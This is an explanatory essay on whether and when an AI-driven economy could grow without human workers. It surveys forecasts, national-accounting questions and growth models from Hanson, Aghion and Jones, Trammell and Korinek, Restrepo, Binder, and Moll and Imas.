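In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagreed, and the magazine Asterisk brought them together. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the resulting exchange, repeats her forecast. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

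Lee's scepticism comes from reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He argues that humanoid robots have a harder job. Their hands lack the touch sensors and fine control of human hands, and a robot that returns to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor can't replace a human body that works for decades and heals its own cuts. Even with a good prototype, he would expect it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable machines.

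Cotra thinks the robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoids a year, and better AI might quickly make them useful. She also thinks that very capable AI could do without such robots by inventing tiny self-copying machines that work more like living cells. Lee doesn't rule this out but expects it to take decades.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Suppose everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of the missing workers knew which settings prevent which faults on particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this know-how, since they badly need more chips, and that a capable enough system could work out the rest by trial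 and error. Her first reply is strong if AI spends years working in the factories before the humans leave. But Lee doubts that companies would gain much by replacing the last workers, who mostly deal with unusual breakdowns.

Lee's most important argument for the labour-free growth definition concerns these last workers. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with cheap specialised machines, hire a person for the rest and then expand production. If every product needed 99 percent less human work, the same workforce could support 100 times as much output, or a little under seven doublings. The economy would take about 150 years to reach that limit at 3 percent growth a year, but less than seven if it doubled every year. Growth could therefore seem independent of labour for a long time while still needing it, though faster growth would make this clear sooner.

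Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people that remainder would involve. Cotra suggests thousands, wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. Lee says tens of millions, because someone has to be at a mine in Chile and someone else in a crawl space with fibre-optic cable. Cotra guesses that today's AI population also depends on tens of millions of people, and would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls. That count would be more informative than either forecast, since both rest mainly on judgement. Cotra and Lee agree that the cost, number and quality of humanoid robots over the next few years would be evidence about who is right.

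### What would be growing?

National accounts can measure production in an economy that has no workers. The United Nations' *Production account*, a draft chapter of the 2025 international rules for measuring GDP, describes production as an activity that an "institutional unit", such as a household or a company, controls and takes responsibility for. The rules list labour among the inputs, but accountants also count electricity from a household's solar panels as production. A factory with no staff would still add to GDP if a company owned it and sold its products.

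Finding customers is a bigger difficulty, because most people pay for things with their wages. Chace argues that if the owners of the machines let everyone else starve, their assets would become useless because they would have no one to sell to. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats 10 fish a day and wants no more. If self-operating nets replace the workers who fish, the nets may be able to catch far more than the owners want and the workers can afford. Output could then fall even though the island's capacity to produce had risen. The labour-free growth definition is about capacity, so under it the Singularity could in principle arrive during a slump.

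Machines might also buy from one another. In Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses the robots to produce steel. Each sells to the other, and both expand even if nobody else wants steel or robots. Accountants normally count the finished robot in GDP as investment and subtract the steel used to make it, an intermediate good, to avoid counting it twice. If the companies doubled their robot output every year, GDP would double every year while household consumption stayed at zero.

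Net output is a more cautious measure because it subtracts what production wears out or uses up. If the companies built 100 robots a year only to replace 100 that had broken, their gross output would be 100 robots and their net output would be zero. The draft rules also subtract the depletion of natural resources, such as the ore in the mine.

Alexander doubts that such loops would form except by accident, because nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. The first companies exist to sell things to people, and later ones exist to supply those companies. But he worries about long supply chains in which each layer serves the one below it slightly badly, until the hundredth has little to do with what any person wants. One of his readers objects that even if AI made billions of people economically irrelevant, a few million extremely rich owners would still want things. Ownership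 therefore matters more than work, because as long as people own the machines, they can direct production towards themselves whether or not they have jobs.

The accounting rules don't make clear whether output would count as production if there were no human owners. They exclude a "purely natural process without any human involvement or direction", as does *Production (national accounts)* from Insee, the French statistics office. In the draft chapter's example, the growth of unmanaged wild fish stocks in international waters is not production, but fish farming is. If robots went on mining quartz after humanity had died out, they would resemble the wild fish because nobody would be in charge of them, but they would also resemble the fish farm because people had set up the industry.

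It would also be unclear which goods were for consumption. In a framework described by the Darden School of Business, Anton Korinek treats both humans and intelligent machines as entities that absorb resources, such as food or electricity, to maintain themselves and supply labour in return. Suppose a power station produces electricity worth 100, and the AI systems that run it use it all. An accountant who treats the AI systems as equipment would subtract the electricity as a cost of production and record no value added. One who treats them as workers would count the electricity as their consumption and record 100. Cotra's milestone avoids the problem because it depends on the number of copies of the AI systems, which could rise even if nobody were left to set prices.

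## Under what conditions can an economy grow without workers?

An economy can grow without workers if machines can do every task that growth depends on and produce more than it takes to replace themselves. For growth to last a very long time, machines would probably have to do research as well. Economists have worked out these conditions in models that vary in how easily machines can replace people. The models show which facts about machines matter, but not when growth without workers might begin.

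### How easily machines can replace people

A standard formula for output is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and a is the weight on machines. Hanson used the same kind of formula to join one growth era to the next. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is 1/(1 − r).

Suppose a is 0.5 and r is −1, so the elasticity is 0.5. The formula simplifies to 2KL/(K + L). With 100 machines and 100 workers, output is 100. If the number of workers stays the same, output rises to about 182 with 1,000 machines and just under 200 with a million. Output can never exceed 2L, however many machines there are, and it is zero without workers. Economists call inputs like these complements.

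Now suppose r is 0.5, so the elasticity is 2. A hundred machines and 100 workers still produce 100, but machines alone produce 0.25K, or 25. Removing the workers cuts output by 75 percent, but the economy can still grow. If it saves 40 percent of its output, it can build 10 new machines in the first year. If 5 percent of machines wear out, it loses 5 and ends the year with 105. Machines and output keep growing by 5 percent a year for ever, and output returns to 100 after about 28 years.

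An elasticity above 1 is not always enough, as the table shows for an economy with the same saving and wear.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 machines and 100 workers | Output if the workers leave | Growth after they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | None |
| 1.25 | 100 | 3.1 | −3.75% a year |
| 1.5 | 100 | 12.5 | 0% |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 5% a year |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 100 | 50 | 15% a year |

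In this example the elasticity has to exceed 1.5. *The Economics of p(doom)* likewise notes that the threshold can lie above 1, depending on the other numbers in the model. Growth also depends on saving, and with an elasticity of 2, an economy that saved only 20 percent of its output would stay the same size. Four of these economies have reached what Cotra calls adequacy, since their machines can produce something unaided, but only two can grow.

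If the workers stay in the economy and the elasticity is 2, their share of income falls from 50 percent when there are 100 machines to about 1 percent when there are a million. But their wages rise about fiftyfold, because the extra machines make each worker more productive. Growth slows towards 5 percent a year, the same rate as without workers, so in the long run they raise output but not its growth rate.

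Today's economy looks more like the first row of the table. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites Young's estimate that the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is about 0.4 to 0.5. But the elasticity can change. When firms find ways to give machines new tasks, machines can replace more labour than such an estimate suggests. A model that predicts growth without workers has to explain how machines come to take on these tasks.

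### Hanson's early models

Machines must also be worth investing in. In his June 1998 essay on the singularity, Hanson described growth as the result of a market for investment. In the familiar slow mode, investors' impatience keeps the rate of return at around 5 percent, and better technology mainly leads people to save more. In the fast mode, people already save about as much as they can, so better technology raises the rate of return and the growth rate. From a very rough extrapolation of past saving, Hanson estimated that the fast mode would arrive around 2150.

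He doubted that any single technology could bring it about much sooner. If an invention makes only some projects very profitable, rival investors race to start them early, and the race uses up the extra profit.

In September 1998, Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced a model of machines that do human work, a technology that might be broad enough. The full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, is a forerunner of the later models. As in Hanson's later picture of the rising sea, computers take over some jobs and make the others more valuable, so wages at first rise with output. Eventually, wages can fall as fast as computer prices, because nobody will pay a person much more than the cost of a machine that does the same work.

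Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years. In the simplest version of the model, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent once machines can replace workers. The formula for growth after the change, with Hanson's numbers, is

growth = (1% + 0.27 × p) / 0.23

where p is the rate at which computer prices fall, about 35 percent a year. The 1 percent is general technical progress. Before the change, computers have a weight of only 0.02, but afterwards they take on labour's weight of 0.25 as well. If p were zero, growth would be about 4.3 percent, no faster than before. Nearly all the acceleration therefore comes from the assumption that computers keep getting cheaper.

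Hanson also considered a case in which customers insist on human service. If human labour kept a weight of 0.05, the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18. It would still need people, because output in this case is zero without them.

### Tasks that stay hard to automate

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, modelled an economy in which output depends on many tasks and each is essential. Machines can do some of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. If b is the share of tasks that machines do, and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, output is

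Y = 1 / [b²/K + (1 − b)²/L]

With unlimited machines, the first term in the brackets disappears and output reaches a ceiling of L/(1 − b)². For 100 workers, the ceiling is 10,000 when machines do 90 percent of tasks, 1 million when they do 99 percent, and 100 million when they do 99.9 percent. In all three cases, output without workers is zero. Machines can produce on their own only when b reaches 1 and the formula becomes Y = K. This supports Lee's argument that the economy could become enormously productive and still depend on a few remaining workers.

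An economy could also grow for ever with a fixed number of workers. Aghion and his co-authors simulated such an economy, which automates a constant fraction of its remaining tasks each year. Growth settled at about 2 percent a year. Although people did an ever smaller share of the tasks, they still earned about two-thirds of all income.

Labour's share of income can be high even when almost all tasks are automated, because of an effect named after the economist William Baumol. When machines make some goods much cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, as has happened with food, and a larger share on work that is essential but hard to improve. The labour share could therefore stay high until shortly before machines took over the last tasks.

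*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes a useful distinction for AI research.

In that 2026 paper, efficiency is how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power, and capability is the share of tasks it can do. In the formula above, greater efficiency is like having more machines, so the ceiling limits its benefits, while greater capability raises the ceiling.

Past automation seems to have raised productivity mainly by extending the range of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, their productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. The figure is rough, because they relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated and when. In their simulations of the future, growth explodes only when machines take over the last essential tasks.

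### When growth runs away

Steady growth of 5 percent a year would satisfy the definition of labour-free growth. Aghion and his co-authors also looked for conditions under which growth would keep accelerating. They distinguished growth rates that rise without limit from output that becomes infinite at a finite date.

If machines do all the work of producing goods, output is AK, where A is the level of technology. The growth rate is then

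growth = g + sA − d

where g is the growth rate of technology, s is the share of output saved, and d is the share of machines that wear out. In the earlier example, A was 0.25 and did not change. If it improved by 2 percent a year, growth would start at 7 percent and reach 17 percent after 35 years, when A had doubled. It would go on rising, but output would never become infinite.

If machines do all the research instead, the formula for new ideas is

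A′ = K × A^φ

As in Sandberg's equation, φ measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce new knowledge. Better technology also leads to more machines, so knowledge speeds up its own growth in two ways. Whenever φ is above zero, output becomes infinite in a finite time. People still make all the goods in this example, so even this economy would produce nothing without them.

Runaway growth might not require full automation of either kind. If the elasticity between tasks is exactly 1, the condition is

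[m / (1 − α)] × [β / (1 − φ)] > 1

where α is the automated share of production tasks, β is the automated share of research tasks, and m is how strongly new ideas raise output. If α, β and φ are all a half, m only has to exceed a half. But this result depends on the elasticity. If it is below 1, as Aghion and colleagues think most natural, the tasks left to people eventually hold growth back.

A superintelligence that could improve its own thinking indefinitely might still face these limits, because it could still depend on physical work. In the model, output explodes only if the superintelligence can also keep making physical work more productive. Although computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, the laws of thermodynamics limit how efficient a power station, for example, can be.

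New ideas may also become harder to find, in which case φ could be zero or negative and automated research would not set off an explosion. In the paper's comparison, AI might be a better fisherman but "wouldn't change what is in the pond". This is a serious objection to runaway growth but a weaker one to labour-free growth, since an economy of self-copying machines can expand for a long time without any new ideas.

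### Automating production and automating research

The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek compared many such models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). They conclude that automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would almost certainly speed up growth, but automating research, so that machines can improve themselves, might not be enough on its own.

Machines can multiply without workers if they can make more machines, even if consumer goods could still need workers. Suppose the stock of machines grows by 10 percent a year without human labour, and machines and workers have equal weight in making consumer goods, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Consumption then grows by 5 percent a year, and the labour share in that sector stays at a half. If people left, consumption would stop but the machines would keep multiplying, much like the robot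 and steel companies that Alexander imagined.

Growth without workers could begin even if robots never become cheaper. Suppose a robot that can do everything a worker does costs as much as 100 ordinary machines, and ordinary machines earn a third of all income. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, firms start building robots once there are 50 ordinary machines per worker, because labour is then expensive enough to justify it. They infer that full automation will probably become profitable eventually, as long as it is possible at some cost. This is a reason to expect growth without workers at some point, though not necessarily soon.

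The effect of automating research depends on how much technology improves when research effort increases. A widely cited estimate for the whole economy implies that doubling research effort eventually improves technology by about 26 percent. Suppose machines do the research and their number doubles. Technology improves by 26 percent, which makes the economy rich enough to buy 26 percent more machines. The added machines improve technology by another 8 percent, and the next round adds less than 3 percent. The feedback dies out, so with a constant population it can't sustain growth by itself.

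Growth would continue without workers if doubling research effort at least doubled the level of technology. Research on computer chips and AI software may meet this condition, according to the estimates that Trammell and Korinek review, although chip research has probably benefited from discoveries in other industries. Large numbers of machines might also work on a problem more effectively than large numbers of people. But shortages could still slow them down, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing power for experiments, good data and human labour among the possible bottlenecks.

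Over a long enough period, growth without workers probably needs both kinds of automation, because the supply of land and minerals is limited. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at less than 5 percent. Suppose the share is exactly 5 percent, the supply of resources is fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between resources and machines is 1. In the earlier example, growth of the machine stock would then slow from 5 percent a year to about 2 percent by the time the stock was a thousand times as large, and stop when it was about a million times as large. Better technology could keep growth going, but without workers, machines would have to invent it.

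If resources are harder to replace than this, growth could stop sooner. Trammell and Korinek doubt this will happen in the near future, because the world uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as it receives from the sun.

### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo's model comes closest to a full theory of labour-free growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AGI makes it possible to do all valuable work with compute, meaning computing power along with the energy and equipment needed for physical tasks. Compute is limited at any moment but grows without end. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

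X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour devoted to it, Q is the compute devoted to it, and α is the compute needed to do one worker's share. If α is 10, for example, 10 units of compute can replace one worker. Some jobs might have a very high α. Restrepo allows that a therapist's human touch could be hard to match, but assumes that enough compute could always make up for it.

The model divides work into two types. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, so output can't rise forever unless more of this work is done or its value rises without limit. Restrepo suggests it may include food and energy production, infrastructure maintenance, science and national defence. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Examples include crafts, hospitality, judicial work and perhaps academic economics.

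Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, meaning work that holds back growth when there is too little of it, though people may still do some of it alongside them. If only people produced energy and compute did everything else, the rest of the economy would grow until a shortage of energy held it back. It would then be worth using some of the compute to produce energy. The same reasoning applies to every other bottleneck. Supplementary work can be left to people, because a shortage of it never holds back growth.

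Once this has happened, and leaving supplementary work aside, output is

Y = A × (Q + αL)

where Q is now total compute and A is how much output a unit of compute produces. Labour and compute are simply added together, with each worker counting as α units of compute. This has a large effect on what happens if people leave.

Suppose there are 100 workers, 10 units of compute can replace each worker, and each unit of compute produces 2 units of output. Each worker then earns 20 units of output, the value of the compute the worker saves.

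| Compute | Output | Wage | Labour share | Fall in output if all workers leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 9,000 | 20,000 | 20 | 10% | 10% |
| 99,000 | 200,000 | 20 | 1% | 1% |

As compute grows, wages stay at 20 and labour's share of income tends to zero. In the long run, output grows at the same rate as compute. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of replacing them, because otherwise firms would automate their jobs. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that in the AGI economy "we would not be missed".

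Workers as a group still earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This argument depends on labour and compute being the only scarce inputs, since the zone would otherwise have to compete for land and energy. Individual wages can still fall. If AI capabilities improve suddenly while compute is plentiful, workers' wages drop at once when their last remaining task is automated. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages adjust smoothly.

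It is hard to say how long the labour share would take to fall. Restrepo estimates that the human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers together perform 10^21, which makes existing computers equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Trammell and Korinek use a lower estimate for the brain and a newer count of chips, and get about 10 million. On either estimate, human brains would still supply most of the world's total computing power if AGI arrived today, so the economy would still need human work for some time.

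Restrepo also lets AI do scientific research. If doubling research effort improves technology by 26 percent, as in the earlier example, output grows a third faster than compute. This doesn't make growth explode, whereas Trammell and Korinek find that automating both production and research usually does. The results differ mainly because a richer economy builds more machines in their models, while in Restrepo's, compute grows at a fixed rate however rich the economy becomes.

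### Objections to the model

In *Discussion*, a reply published with Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute could replace athletes, because people watch sport for the human effort. They add that this may not matter much, since labour-free growth doesn't require machines to do every job, only a set of jobs that lets output increase without limit. That condition is easier to meet than full automation.

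They are more worried about the assumption that doubling labour and compute always doubles output. Scarce materials such as rare-earth metals might prevent this. Trammell and Korinek answer that these metals are common in low concentrations, so enough energy would make them available. Tastes could also be a problem. As people get richer, they spend more of their income on services such as healthcare and education. If they insisted on getting these from other people, work that looked supplementary could become a bottleneck.

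The three economists also question the promised gains for workers. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no AI, but today's economy is already partly automated, and automating the rest could lower wages. The owners of AI might also become powerful enough to pay workers less than their labour is worth.

Their most important objection concerns the growth of compute. Annual gains in processors' performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013, although graphics chips, which most AI runs on, kept improving for longer. If computer prices fell by only 8 percent a year, Hanson's formula would give growth of about 14 percent instead of 45. Better algorithms can make up for slower progress in chips. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed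 the equivalent of a 45-fold increase. But algorithms also have limits, and once both chips and algorithms stop improving, more computing power costs proportionally more money.

Thompson and colleagues supported their doubts with ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI system had scored 16 percent after enormous increases in spending, but later systems have scored far higher. Their point about cost has held up better. A machine that can do a job may still cost more than a person. They cite a study of computer vision which found that, for many tasks AI could already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

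*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that if companies use more and more AI labour without enough people to check it, some of the apparent output may be worthless or even damage the equipment and systems on which later production depends. Checking would then be a bottleneck too. Restrepo rules out this bottleneck by assuming that AI can do all valuable work, but that would be false if AI could not be trusted to check itself.

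For the labour-free growth definition, the largest gap in Restrepo's model is that it simply assumes that compute will grow. If the 100 workers leave when there are 99,000 units of compute, output falls by only 1 percent, to 198,000. But if some of them were the only ones who could replace worn-out chips, compute would start to shrink, and output would shrink with it. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether machines could mine the materials, make the chips and build the power stations themselves.

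## Could growth speed up without replacing labour, or the reverse?

Growth can speed up while the economy still needs workers, as it did in the industrial revolution. An economy could also stop needing workers without growing any faster, although that has never happened. The two definitions of the Singularity therefore describe different events.

| | The economy still needs workers | The economy could grow without workers |
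|---|---|---|
| Growth jumps and stays high | The industrial revolution | Robots that quickly build more robots and factories |
| Growth stays near its present rate | Automation over the past century | Robots that do every job but multiply slowly |

### Fast growth that still needs workers

Industrial machinery let each worker produce more, but somebody still had to run it. A future jump in growth could begin the same way. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models what AI might do to the economy by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. People still do the rest of the cognitive work, so the economy could not run without them. Workers' total pay might even rise,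 because economic growth of more than a third would outweigh the fall in their share.

It is less clear that such growth would last. Suppose machines take over half of all work, and the people who did it move to the other half, so that output doubles. The switch adds about 2.3 percent a year to growth if it takes 30 years, or about 15 percent a year if it takes five. Either way, growth falls back once the switch is over, and a temporary surge doesn't meet the growth-era definition.

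Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) list three possible causes of a tenfold acceleration: rapid automation of this kind, the fast growth of an AI workforce, and a return to increasing returns, where doubling every input more than doubles output. The last two could last longer than a one-time switch.

In a model built by the research group Epoch AI, growth could exceed 20 percent a year when AI had automated only 30 percent of tasks, which was earlier than the group expected. Growth above 30 percent a year required AI to automate 50 to 70 percent of tasks. In the simplest case, where every task is essential and all displaced workers find other work, automating 30 percent of tasks lets the same workforce produce about 43 percent more, enough for two years of growth at 20 percent. Sustaining that pace would require automating still more tasks.

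### Robots that build robots

The best-known account of fast growth without workers is the "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that robots and their factories could at first double about once a year. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into three phases: AI directs human workers, then autonomous machines copy themselves, and finally manufacturers place individual atoms precisely. They discuss a case for weekly doubling times and the limits natural resources would set. Growth might speed up in the first phase, but labour-free growth could begin only in the second. The two definitions could therefore give different dates for the Singularity, even within one industrial explosion.

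In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates the speed from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder uses John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand. Suppose an economy starts the year with 100 robots and 100 tonnes of steel, and uses them all up in production. Each new robot takes 0.1 of an old robot and 0.4 tonnes of steel, and each new tonne of steel takes 0.4 of a robot and 0.1 tonnes of steel. The economy can make 200 robots from 20 robots and 80 tonnes of steel, and 200 tonnes of steel from the remaining 80 robots and 20 tonnes, so it doubles every year if it reinvests everything.

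Using American tables for 2017 that cover 402 industries, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Allowing for the time it takes to build factories lengthens the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change it, because they are a small part of total output. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

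In this calculation, an automated economy grows faster mainly because it reinvests more. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, since extra factories are of little use without extra workers to staff them. If robots could staff the factories, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the supply of goods and services for people.

The start would be slower because there are few robots today, and Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown several times larger, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels might double only about every two years. Other minerals matter less because mining accounts for about 1 percent of output.

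Epoch AI identifies a more immediate limit, the supply of high-precision reducers, which are the gears in a robot's joints. Current supplies would be enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, some 30 times current production. Production of robots of all kinds doubles about every three years on average. At that pace, humanoid production would reach the limit in about 15 years, or in five if it doubled every year. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise the limit as demand grows, so the limit is more likely to delay an industrial explosion than to prevent one.

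Binder's calculation is useful because it uses real data on how much it takes to produce machinery. But the tables record what factories buy, and they can't show whether robots could do the work of the people inside. Binder assumes that AGI has arrived, while acknowledging that current AI is not close to it. Timothy B. Lee's doubts about robot hands and unwritten factory knowledge apply to this assumption, so even exact figures in the tables would not resolve them.

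### Large gains in capability with modest growth

Automation has not always sped up growth. Aghion and colleagues trace automation back at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip, but note that growth was roughly constant over most of the twentieth century. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that even rapid progress in AI has so far had only a small effect on overall American productivity. Productivity has recently been growing faster, but the paper attributes this mainly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

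Moll and Imas (*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, 2026) think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but that growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which would be at least twice today's rate of about 2 percent but far below the usual thresholds for explosive growth.

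Moll and Imas dispute several forecasts from the AI industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 percent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that growth could reach 30 percent or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but in the words they quote, Douglas doesn't say how long each doubling would take. Two doublings in ten years would require only about 15 percent growth a year.

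To judge such forecasts, Moll and Imas recommend asking how rich people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate.

| Growth per year | Size of the economy after 15 years, if it starts at 1 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 |
| 4–5% | 1.8–2.1 |
| 10–15% | 4.2–8.1 |
| 30% | 51 |
| 100% | about 33,000 |

Growth would also take time to rise. If it stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average about 6 percent over the next ten for the economy to double by year 15. This exercise guards against careless forecasts, but it tests them only against intuitions that people formed in a slowly growing economy.

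Moll and Imas agree that growth theory allows an explosion, and they produce one with a standard textbook model. They argue that it would require five assumptions to hold together:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People go on spending heavily on whatever machines produce, with no essential work, materials or human services left over.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
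- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

If the five assumptions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three. But they are not independent; for instance, AI that could quickly automate the whole economy would probably be able to automate research as well.

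Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) criticises the assumption about buyers. It argues that most economic studies of AI cover only how much more people could produce, and few address what the extra production would be for. Growth reflects how well an economy satisfies people's wants, so doing the same office work faster may add little if nobody wants more of it. This is a good objection to forecasts that simply add up the hours AI could save, but it is weaker against Binder, who estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

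### When computing gets cheaper

The assumption that people will go on spending on what machines produce is close to an older argument in the economist John Quiggin's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005). Prompted by Kurzweil's book, Quiggin asked what would happen if computing became a thousand times cheaper over 20 years. Computers might do much the same things as before, almost for free, and their contribution to growth would fade. Or digital methods might spread to more and more industries, which would then grow as fast as computing. In communications, for example, technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990 wherever digital methods could be used.

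When computing gets cheaper, whether people spend more or less on it depends on the elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly purchases respond to price. If the elasticity is 1, halving the price doubles the amount of computing people buy, so their spending stays the same. If it is below 1, they buy more but spend less. If it is above 1, they spend more.

Suppose computing starts at 5 percent of all spending and its price halves every two years, while spending on everything else stays the same. After 20 years, small differences in elasticity have very large effects:

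| Elasticity of demand for computing | Computing's share of spending | What computing adds to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 0.03 percentage points |
| 1 | 5% | 2 percentage points |
| 1.1 | 9.5% | 4.4 percentage points |
| 1.5 | 63% | 43 percentage points |

Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, called this a knife-edge, because growth stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to 1. Quiggin suggested that it might be, because in weather forecasting, and perhaps eventually in most problems, each equal improvement takes a much larger increase in computing than the last. If every extra day of reliable forecasts took ten times as much computing, a tenfold fall in price would buy only one more day. Quiggin was not convinced that the Singularity was near, but did not rule out a few years of extremely fast growth.

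The debate over Moll and Imas's essay led Quiggin to return to this argument, which he republished in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026). The following month, he applied it to the price of using AI in a new introduction to *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). He wrote that superintelligent agents could let AI take over the economy, but that AI might instead transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. He found the more limited outcome "a bit more plausible" and thought it would mean heavy losses for investors in data centres.

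Recent spending on AI is weak evidence for what will happen over decades, because the elasticity can change. If AI could control robots well, people could buy computing instead of hiring a builder or a cleaner, and demand for computing might then rise sharply. Quiggin's argument also doesn't settle whether the economy would still need workers, because computing could make up 63 percent of spending while people still built the chips and repaired the power lines.

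### The case for explosive growth anyway

Binder addressed several of these objections a month before Moll and Imas published them. He says human services may well become expensive relative to manufactured goods, but a shortage of babysitters or singers wouldn't stop robots from building more factories. Research may also become harder, but his calculation doesn't include research. If he is right, physical output could grow explosively without the automated research that Moll and Imas consider necessary.

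He also argues that a few tasks machines can't do would not hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of labour. Binder expects that by then somebody would have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks too. The 20-fold estimate assumes that displaced workers can do the work that remains. Former drivers could not immediately replace the engineers who maintain chip factories, so specialised work might hold growth back sooner than he suggests.

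Companies might take years to adopt AGI, but Binder considers a few years unimportant when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The delay matters a great deal to Moll and Imas's claim, which is about the next 10 to 15 years. If AGI arrived in 2045 and set off an industrial explosion, both sides could be right.

Moll and Imas also use a different measure from Binder. They discuss GDP, while he measures physical output and doesn't try to convert it into GDP, because the explosion would disrupt the prices that any conversion needs. His work is therefore a strong reply to anyone who says that machines could not multiply quickly, but it doesn't show that official growth figures would reach 10 percent.

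In a more cautious reply, Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the pace of automation, and conclude that none is decisive. They consider a tenfold acceleration in growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour.

Some of the people involved in this debate have bet on whether growth will speed up. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen stake $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. At these odds, they come out ahead on average if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent, so they need not think it likely. The result would not settle whether the economy still needed workers. Growth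 like that in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which reaches 15.4 percent in total and slightly less per person, could meet the bet's threshold while most people still had jobs.

Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups still disagree widely because they start from different assumptions about the world, regardless of what they believe about AI. Moll and Imas suggest that people in the AI industry may extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't apply to Binder's tables, which describe construction, machining and mining as well as computing.

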